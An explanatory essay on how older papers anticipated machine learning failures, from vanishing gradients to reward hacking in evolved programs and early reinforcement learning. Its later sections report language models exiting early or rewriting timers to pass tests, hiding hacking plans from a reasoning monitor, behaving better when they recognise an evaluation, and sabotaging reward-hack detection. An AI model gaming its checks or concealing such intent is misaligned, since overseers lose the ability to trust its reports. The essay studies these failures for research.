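# How well neglected papers from before deep learning anticipated modern machine learning failures

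## What counts as anticipating a failure

Machine learning studies programs that learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error. A failure mode is any way in which such programs do something their designers did not want, and which recurs from one system to the next. Some programs score well on the objective their designers wrote down without doing what the designers wanted it to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Others misread an adversarial example, an image that someone has altered to fool them, or rely on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the right answer only in the training data.

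Most research on these failure modes dates from after 2012, when large neural networks became the field's dominant tool. But people in machine learning, control theory, evolutionary computation and cognitive science described several of them in print between about 1980 and 2010. How well these older papers anticipated the later failures depends a good deal on how broadly "anticipate" is defined. In casual use, the word covers both a proof that a method must fail and a passing remark that machines are literal-minded.

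### How a learning system is trained

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In a neural network, most of those numbers are weights. Each unit takes the outputs of other units, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Units are usually arranged in layers, and a deep network has many of them.

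The training data are the examples used to set the weights, such as labeled photographs or transcribed recordings. A loss function measures the network's mistakes on those examples as a single number, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986, is the standard way to compute the gradient. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find each weight's part of the gradient.

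In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in a game, robot or simulation) learns from a numerical reward instead of labelled answers. It receives the reward after its actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more over time. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and that rule is only a stand-in for what the person wants.

The loss is computed only on the training set, but the designers care about generalisation, which is the ability to do well on cases outside it. A network can bring its training loss close to zero and still generalise badly, and the designers can't detect this from the training loss alone.

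Very little in this outline was new in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin with a deep network called AlexNet. They trained it on more than a million labelled photographs using graphics processors. AlexNet learned by backpropagation and gradient descent, as earlier networks had, but with more data, faster hardware and some changes in design. Over the following years, deep networks displaced other methods in speech, vision and language, and failures once treated as curiosities in small networks began to appear in products.

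### Neglect and rediscovery

A paper is neglected if the community that later rediscovered its finding rarely cites it, even if another field knows it well. For example, a paper can be standard reading for control engineers but unknown to people who train neural networks. A community rediscovers a finding when it later finds the same phenomenon without using the earlier paper.

Rediscovery is common in science. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) says that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries, sometimes almost simultaneously and sometimes years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them in 1922. Sociologists favoured the explanation that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators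 are working on the problem. If so, a team that rediscovers in 2015 what somebody published in 1992 need not have been careless, since many more people had the machines to find it by then. The loss comes when nobody builds on the earlier work. Merton observed that this had happened to the idea of multiple discovery itself, which had surfaced repeatedly for centuries while hardly anyone developed it.

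A low citation count does not prove that a paper was neglected. A field can absorb a finding so completely that people use and teach it without citing whoever found it. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation", as Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. Telling absorption from neglect requires checking whether later researchers knew the finding, however it reached them.

### A five-level scale

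An anticipation is an earlier published account of a failure that people later treated as new. Anticipations fall into five levels, depending on how much of the failure they describe.

| Level | What the earlier text contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Analogy only | A comparison or general worry that resembles the later failure, with no learning system behind it |
| 2. Anecdote | A report that some system once behaved this way, without enough detail for a reader to check |
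| 3. Demonstrated phenomenon | An experiment or worked case in which the failure appears and which others could repeat |
| 4. Explained mechanism | An account of why the failure happens, backed by mathematics or controlled tests |
| 5. Mechanism with a remedy or conditions | The explanation, together with a way to reduce the failure or a statement of when it occurs and when it does not |

A paper gets the highest level that its own words support. If it offers a remedy found by trial and error and doesn't explain why the remedy works, it stays at level 3. The scale measures content, not influence. An anecdote that every student hears may prevent more trouble than a theorem nobody reads, but that doesn't raise its level.

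### The scale applied to vanishing gradients

Around 1990 researchers were struggling to train recurrent networks, in which units feed their outputs back into the network so that early inputs can affect later outputs. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) recalled that in their own experiments such networks had settled on solutions that used recent inputs and missed distant ones. Michael Mozer had found much the same. These results belong at level 3 because they demonstrated the failure without establishing its cause.

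*Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks"), Sepp Hochreiter's June 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, explained why recurrent networks can fail to learn from distant time steps. Hochreiter (1991) treated a recurrent network as an ordinary network with one layer for each time step and followed the error signal back through it. At every step, backpropagation multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. The usual activation function at the time was the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with outputs between 0 and 1. When a unit's output is y, the slope is y(1 − y), which peaks at 0.25 when y = 0.5. With weights of one, ten layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25¹⁰, just under one millionth. The weights at the far end then get almost no correction, so the network does not learn from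 what happened there.

Hochreiter's own figures imply faster decay. In his experiments the outputs of the units mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of 0.22, and his initial weights had an average size of 0.1. Along a single path the signal therefore shrinks to about a fiftieth at each step. An error reaches a distant unit by many paths, but he assumed that each path's contribution was equally likely to be positive or negative, so most of them cancel. Even with sixteen units, the largest network he plotted, less than a tenth of the signal remains after each step. Larger weights give limited help, because they push the outputs towards 0 or 1, where the slope is smaller. If the product of weights and slopes exceeds one, the signal grows exponentially instead. In networks with some weights held fixed, he had seen the remaining weights grow until they overflowed the computer's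 number format.

This is an explained mechanism, level 4, and Hochreiter went further by proposing two ways around the problem. One was to shorten the input sequence. The other was to build the network so that all weights enter the gradient at roughly the same scale, with memory units that can carry information for any length of time. To shorten the sequence, he used an idea from his adviser, Jürgen Schmidhuber. One network learns to predict the next input and passes only the inputs it failed to predict to a second network. In one test, the system had to report at the end which of two eleven-symbol sequences it had received, and the sequences differed only in the first symbol. After the predicting network had trained on 100 sequences, the second network learned the task in another 100. A conventional recurrent network needed 50,000 at the same learning rate, and 5,000 at a rate ten times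 higher.

On a harder task, with three networks stacked and learning simultaneously, the method succeeded in 8 of 20 runs. Conventional recurrent networks failed in five trials, the longest of which ran to 750,000 sequences. Hochreiter pointed out that shortening works only if the input has regularities to predict. A partial remedy with a stated limit is enough for level 5.

Bengio and colleagues reached the same level in a different way. They set a very simple task in which a single recurrent unit had to hold one bit of information, fixed by the first three inputs, while random noise arrived for the rest of a twenty-step sequence. Training seldom succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and success became extremely rare as they lengthened the sequence. Their theory explained that a network can hold a bit securely only if its state stays in a region where small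 disturbances die away. The influence of the early state on later ones then dies away too, and the gradient measures that influence. A network of this kind therefore cannot both store information robustly and learn efficiently by gradient descent over long spans. This trade-off fully qualifies as a condition of failure, and it is more general than a calculation based on sigmoid slopes.

It is harder to judge whether any of this work was neglected. A student thesis written in German and never published in a journal looks like the kind of document that gets overlooked. Its best-known advocate, Schmidhuber, is an interested party because the student was his. His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) credits the student with discovering the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem", and his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls the thesis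 a milestone.

The thesis was arguably neglected, at least by readers without German, but its finding was not. In 2013, *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, by Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, opened by calling vanishing and exploding gradients "widely known" and referred readers to the 1994 paper for the details. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already published a lasting remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that keeps the error signal from fading. People who trained deep networks after 2012 thus knew about the failure before they encountered it. Textbooks now teach the problem and the remedy together. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) notes that clipping oversized gradients deals with explosion, whereas learning over long spans requires a different architecture, and then introduces the LSTM. Vanishing gradients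 are among the strongest anticipations on record, but they don't count as an overlooked warning.

### Hindsight, precursors and what a fixed scale can do

Anyone who grades an old paper today knows what happened after it was written. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, and for most of these groups the report was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage. In all 24 comparisons, across four events and six versions of the experiment, students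 who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. For instance, students who read only the passage put the likelihood of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% for those who had read that the British won.

Asking people to disregard the outcome did not reduce hindsight bias much. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess the answers of fellow students who had not read the outcome, the difference was 8.7 points. According to *I knew it all along*, a later work on the bias, he found in 1977 that it persisted even after he had described it to people and told them to avoid it.

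Knowing the outcome also changed which evidence Fischhoff's students thought relevant, a more troubling result for anyone reading old papers. They rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory, 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 4.28 among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In the same way, one paragraph of a 1990 paper will stand out to a reader who knows about adversarial examples, though it may not have stood out to anyone in 1990.

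Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 (890 participants, an effect of 0.60 standard deviations), and two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The size of the effect in historical stories is therefore less certain than the original figures suggest. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found the bias in judgments of research results in 1977, a task closer to grading old papers. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

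Historians of science criticize searches of this kind. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem used the phrase "virus of the precursor" for the habit of combing the past for forerunners of modern scientific reason, as Moro Abadía (2009) explains in *Presentación*. His objection rested on the view, described in *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology*, that science makes sense only in the historical setting in which it develops. The encyclopedia article *Precursorism* lists anachronism, cherry-picked evidence and inattention to how people at the time saw things as symptoms, and gives Pierre Duhem's histories of medieval science as an example. An engineer who studied noise on telephone lines was not doing early research on adversarial examples, even if some of the equations match.

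The complaint is valid against loose claims of anticipation, but it can't rule out every claim. Merton's cases show that people do discover the same thing more than once. A failure mode is also something a machine does, so whether two papers describe the same one depends partly on how the machines behave. For example, the maximum slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 regardless of when a paper was written.

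Fixing the scale in advance and applying it to the original text limits both dangers. Telling graders to forget what they know would be useless, as Fischhoff's students showed. Instead, graders judge whether the text contains an experiment, a derivation or a remedy, and they have to point to the passage. They don't judge how foreseeable the failure was in 1991, which hindsight would distort. Requiring a passage also answers much of the historians' worry. For example, a passage in Hochreiter's thesis shows that his work on recurrent networks also anticipated the trouble with deep networks that have no feedback loops. He wrote that an error signal must travel a long way either around the loops of a recurrent network or through correspondingly many layers of a network without loops, and his analysis applies to both.

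Graders will still disagree about borderline cases, especially over whether a short report is an anecdote or a demonstration. The scale also doesn't correct for how the papers were selected. People usually look for an old paper because its warning came true, and papers gathered that way would look prophetic under any scale. Estimating a hit rate, the share of old warnings that later came true, requires a sample chosen without regard to outcome.

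## Reward hacking in evolved programs and early reinforcement learning

The idea behind reward hacking is older than the programs that displayed it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more weight a number carries in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, liken both laws to what happens when a computer searches for whatever scores best on a simple measure. Goodhart and Campbell were writing about people and institutions, not learning systems, so their laws belong at level 1 of the scale. By 1983, a published report had described reward hacking in a working program.

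### The rule that credited itself

Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko could also modify its own heuristics to search for better ones. Every item in the program had a number between 0 and 1000, called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been so far. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth.

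*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes H59, one of the first heuristics that the EURISKO program produced. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat's group was excited but could not see why the rule was so valuable. After watching it closely, they found that whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account, adds that the rule did nothing else useful.

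The group had trouble preventing this because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard written into it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rest of the system could not modify it. Researchers now call such behaviour reward tampering, meaning an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking.

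Lenat described the episode in one paragraph. He printed neither the text of H59 nor a record of the run, so readers cannot check the story, and it stays at level 2, an anecdote. That grade is a little harsh, because Lenat gave a believable cause and described a remedy that engineers still use when they keep a program's scoring code out of the program's reach.

Eurisko's best-known success shows how much what counts as a hack depends on what somebody wanted. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Most contestants built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with big guns. Eurisko's fleet had ninety-six ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, plus one tiny unarmed vessel that hardly any enemy could hit. Eurisko won easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but it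 won again, and they told Lenat that another victory would end the tournaments. Lenat had asked for a winning fleet and got one, so nothing had failed for him, but the organisers might reasonably have felt that their rules no longer measured what they were meant to.

### Falling creatures and a perfect landing

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs and scores each one with a formula called the fitness function. It then copies the best scorers with random changes and repeats the cycle. The experimenter's intent enters the procedure only through the formula.

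In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small networks that moved their joints. He wanted creatures that walked, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid instead. They fell over at the start of the trial, which turned their height into speed, and some went further by somersaulting. Anyone who looked at the animation could see the problem. Sims dealt with it by letting each body settle under gravity before scoring began.

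Sims's swimming creatures exposed faults in the simulator. It calculated motion in small time steps by a crude method that accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and used the energy these errors created to shoot through the water. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims warned in 1994 that any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error, would inevitably be found and exploited. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also offers a video of "bloopers" in which the creatures cheat in unexpected ways.

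This work reaches level 3. Sims described the simulation in enough detail for others to build their own, and a later experimenter, Peter Krcah, had the same problem on a different platform. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but some runs produced motionless towers. He then ruled out towers by scoring the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah discovered this only by watching the creatures, because the scores alone looked like excellent jumping.

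In 1997 Robert Feldt applied evolution to a more practical problem, software for stopping aircraft on a short runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and a computer decides how hard to brake the drums. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) sets out the requirements. The aircraft weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kilograms and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program has to stop them within 335 metres without putting more than 360 kilonewtons on the cable, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, or exceeding the strength of the airframe. A program's score is the sum of its penalties for violating these requirements, so a perfect program scores zero.

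Feldt expected slow progress, so he was suspicious when nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs were braking with such enormous force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, which was the largest error it could make. A search that keeps the top scorer also tends to keep whatever the scoring got most wrong.

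Feldt concluded from the experience that engineers could evolve programs before writing any real software, to find what a specification overlooks. For his 1999 paper, he took 400 braking programs he had evolved in an earlier project, examined how each performed on 10,000 test cases, and used the pattern of failures to question the requirements. Lehman and colleagues note that others later credited this line of work with helping to start the field of search-based software engineering. The overflow is still a level 2 case because we know of it from a story told two decades later.

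### The circling bicycle

Reinforcement learning had the same difficulty in a different form. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task has almost nothing to learn from, because random behaviour rarely reaches the end. Animal trainers avoid this by rewarding small steps toward the goal, a practice called shaping, which researchers borrowed in the 1990s.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their early attempts, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near the starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward function caused this, because the agent was rewarded for the half of each circle that it rode towards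 the goal. Anyone could reproduce the result by rebuilding the simulation, so this example is clearly level 3.

In a simplified version, suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, once. Riding 10 metres forward and 10 metres back earns 10 points per lap and leaves the agent where it began. After 100 laps, or 2 kilometres of riding, it has also earned 1,000 points, and it can keep earning more indefinitely.

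The obvious repair is to charge for retreat what the agent earns for advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this repair belongs to a general family, and that every member of the family is safe. First, choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. They called it a potential, by analogy with height in physics: a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height overall, whatever the route. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the bonus

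γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ raised to the power t.

To see why this is harmless, add up the bonuses along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After n steps all that remains is

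γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every way of behaving, or policy, gets the same amount added to its score, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still the best with it. (If a task can end, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state, and the sum comes out the same.)

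For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, a rider who goes 10 metres out and back collects +10 and then −10, for a total of 0. With discounting, a rider who starts 1,000 metres from the goal collects a total of 1,000 points in bonuses, either by the time it arrives or over an infinite ride if it circles forever. The bonus therefore favours neither rider, and only the original reward for reaching the goal makes arriving better than circling. The bonus does change how soon the agent gets useful feedback, and so how fast it can learn.

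*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows, conversely, that any added reward without this form may lead to a worse policy on some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to such rewards. These included the bicycle and a robot footballer that earned points for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. The paper is firmly at level 5 because it contains an explanation, a proof, a remedy and a statement of when the remedy is necessary. It wasn't neglected either, as potential-based shaping soon became a standard tool of reinforcement learning.

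### When a stand-in reward is safe

The guarantee covers only the bonus, so if the original reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake. No choice of Φ would have got Sims's creatures to walk, because falling over gave them the highest average speed.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues took up this wider problem, calling two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because raising that score can never leave the owner worse off. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together, so that reward is unsafe. Small differences in how much the owner values each room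 can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, rewarding the robot equally for each room is still safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) to cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3).

Safe stand-in rewards exist in this toy house because the robot has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is safe only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

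Their argument is simplest for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. Suppose two rewards are safe together, and take one policy that is best on both and another that is worst on both. By choosing between these two with the right odds, the agent can match any third policy's score on either reward. If the two rewards require different odds, then odds halfway between will beat the third policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. The same odds must therefore match each policy's score on both rewards, so the two rewards must rank all policies alike. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward preserves its ranking because the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's score.

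Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a true reward and its proxy as hackable even if training would never find a change in behavior that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Experiments suggest that training finds such changes fairly often. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some cases both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

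Skalse and colleagues add that, as far as they knew, the study by Pan and colleagues was the first peer-reviewed work to focus on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues' study came out 39 years after Lenat's paragraph and 23 years after the theorem on shaping, which Skalse and colleagues cite. Reinforcement learning researchers had remembered the theorem but treated the failure that prompted it as a nuisance in reward design rather than a subject of study.

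### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

In most of these cases, the experimenter could see the exploit by looking at what the system did, but Charles Ofria found one that evaded his measurements. He worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for processing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study how organisms come to tolerate harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from getting any faster.

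Lehman and colleagues describe Ofria's method. After each mutation, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then, to Ofria's confusion, began to rise. He had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Mutants that happened to stop replicating when they received those inputs passed the test and went back into the population, where they replicated quickly.

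Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so that no organism could tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the speed-enhancing tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment, instead of relying on the separate test, and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

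Developers of current language models face a similar difficulty when a model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves better than it otherwise would. The resemblance is limited, because Ofria's organisms had no notion of a test. Deletion spared the ones that reacted to certain inputs in a certain way. A language model can pick up on many clues, including ones its testers have not thought of, and may write in its reasoning that the situation looks artificial. Both of Ofria's findings still apply, however. Removing whatever fails a test also selects for behaviour that the test does not detect, and making the test realistic only partly solves this problem.

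### Agents that inherit their goals

Lenat, Sims and Feldt each wrote a measure of success that a search then exploited. In a 1991 paper, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world where each agent had its own built-in measure. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, based on what it sensed, and stayed fixed for life. The action network chose what to do next. The agent learned to repeat actions that were followed by a rise in the score and to avoid those followed by a fall.

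Each agent learned from its own evaluation network, without a reward defined by the researchers. An agent that ate and avoided danger lived long enough to reproduce, and its offspring inherited its evaluation network with small changes. Evolution thus selected for survival and reproduction, while each agent learned to pursue whatever its evaluation network rated highly. Ackley and Littman remarked that every agent stakes its life on the reliability of its evaluation function. If the network rated a predator highly, learning would make the agent better at approaching predators.

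Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* recounts a related result from Ackley's artificial world. Ackley looked through the genes of its most successful creatures, noticed resources that they were not using and edited the genes so that the creatures would use those resources. The edited creatures did better on the individual measure than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those of the creatures that had evolved unaided, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations.

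The gap between what an agent is selected for and what it pursues has become a central concern in AI safety. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a model with its own objective, which matches the training objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated something close to this in 2022. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had not learned to seek the coin itself.

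Unlike the fault behind the circling bicycle, this failure could not have been found by reading the reward function. Randløv and Alstrøm's function rewarded riding in circles, whereas the CoinRun reward was correct. Ackley and Littman's agents kept the evaluation in a separate network that anyone could inspect. Researchers on deep networks lack that advantage, because nobody can point in advance to the part of a large trained model that holds the goal, if there is one.

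### A collection of stories

Much of what people know about these early cases comes from the 2018 collection. Its organisers asked mailing lists in evolutionary computation and artificial life for first-hand accounts of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues found that most such stories had spread by word of mouth, within research groups and as amusing asides in conference talks. An experimenter whose program exploits a bug usually fixes the bug and reports the corrected run.

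The 32 anecdotes fall into four groups: cases where the fitness function rewarded the wrong thing, cases where evolution exploited a fault in software or hardware, successes that went beyond what the experimenter expected, and solutions that resembled those in nature. Only the first two groups are reward hacking in the usual sense. Lehman and colleagues judged that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they actually selected. The collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the organisers called it a "greatest hits" selection and people don't submit ordinary cases in which the fitness function worked as intended.

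Its examples still cover an impressive range. An algorithm that designed lens systems beat the best published designs by a factor of two, but one lens in its design was more than 20 metres thick. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at a single point. They patched their energy model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In a 1997 student tournament of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by choosing a square so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board.

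The cases closest to present-day practice involve GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, using the number of tests a program passes as its fitness function. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score. When processor time was limited, GenProg produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which used no processor time.

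### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Many of these are programming tasks with tests like GenProg's, and the models exploit the tests in similar ways. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model in training had learned to make programs exit before the tests ran, or to raise an error that caused the tests to be skipped. The plan often appeared in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such reasoning, it kept hacking but no longer wrote about it. Ofria's first test similarly removed the organisms that showed the behaviour and left those that did not.

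How often this happens depends heavily on the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published counts for OpenAI's model o3 in June 2025. On a set of research engineering tasks, the model hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30%. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087, under 1%. METR thought this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the engineering tasks. In one of those tasks, the model was supposed to make a program faster but rewrote the timer instead. Like H59, it changed the record of its performance without improving the performance itself.

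METR also asked o3 whether its behaviour in such a case matched what the user wanted, and it answered no in all ten trials. No system from the 1980s or 1990s could have given that answer, because none contained any description of its designer's wishes apart from the score. Hacking by current models can't be explained, as the old failures often were, by the machine having no idea what people meant. Better understanding has not by itself stopped the hacking.

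Nothing in the early work suggested, either, that hacking might spread to other kinds of misconduct. Feldt's programs could only brake aircraft, so their exploits had no effect outside the simulator. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported giving a general-purpose model documents that explained how to cheat on certain programming tasks, then training it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that were open to those cheats. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour, which it had not been trained to engage in. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

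The documents made the cheats easier to find than they would normally be, so the 12% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary training run would end this way. MacDiarmid and colleagues' most effective countermeasure, which nobody in 1999 would have thought of, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. Ng and colleagues had fixed the bicycle agent's behaviour by changing its rewards, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the rewards the same and changed only what they told the model about them.

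## Inputs made to fool a classifier, from network inversion to spam filters

In reward hacking, a training algorithm finds a flaw in the score without anyone directing it to. People can also search for flaws on purpose, by looking for inputs that a finished classifier gets wrong. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Neural network researchers ran such searches in the late 1980s to see what their networks had learned, and security researchers ran them from 2004 to see how spammers might get past a filter. Deep learning researchers described adversarial examples in 2013, but security researchers have since disputed that this work was the first of its kind.

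### Running a network backwards

Network inversion holds a network's weights fixed, unlike training, and adjusts the input until a chosen output appears. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes the procedure for a network that reads handwritten digits. To find an input that the network will classify as an 8, an experimenter fills the input grid with random dots, runs the network forward and measures how far its output is from a confident 8. Backpropagation carries this error back through the layers, as it does in training, but continues to the input grid, where it shows how changing each pixel would change the error. The experimenter shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process until the network classifies the input as an 8.

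Ronald Williams, one of the three researchers who made backpropagation popular in 1986, published the idea of network inversion that same year. He inverted a network trained on data from NETtalk, a program that learned to pronounce English text. His paper is the earliest listed in *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a reply by Alexander Linden, of the German research centre GMD, to a request for references on an internet discussion group. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, warned that the result depends on where the search starts, and recommended inversion for testing how reliable a network is. Their paper came three years after Williams's, but they had found the method independently, according to *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999).

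Vasconcelos trained networks on postcode digits from British envelopes and then inverted them. The resulting patterns, which the networks accepted as the digits 0 to 9, were so deformed that a person would not have taken them for numerals. He credits Linden and Kindermann with one of the first detailed studies of this problem, who had pointed out that such a network can classify random patterns as confidently as the best examples of its training classes.

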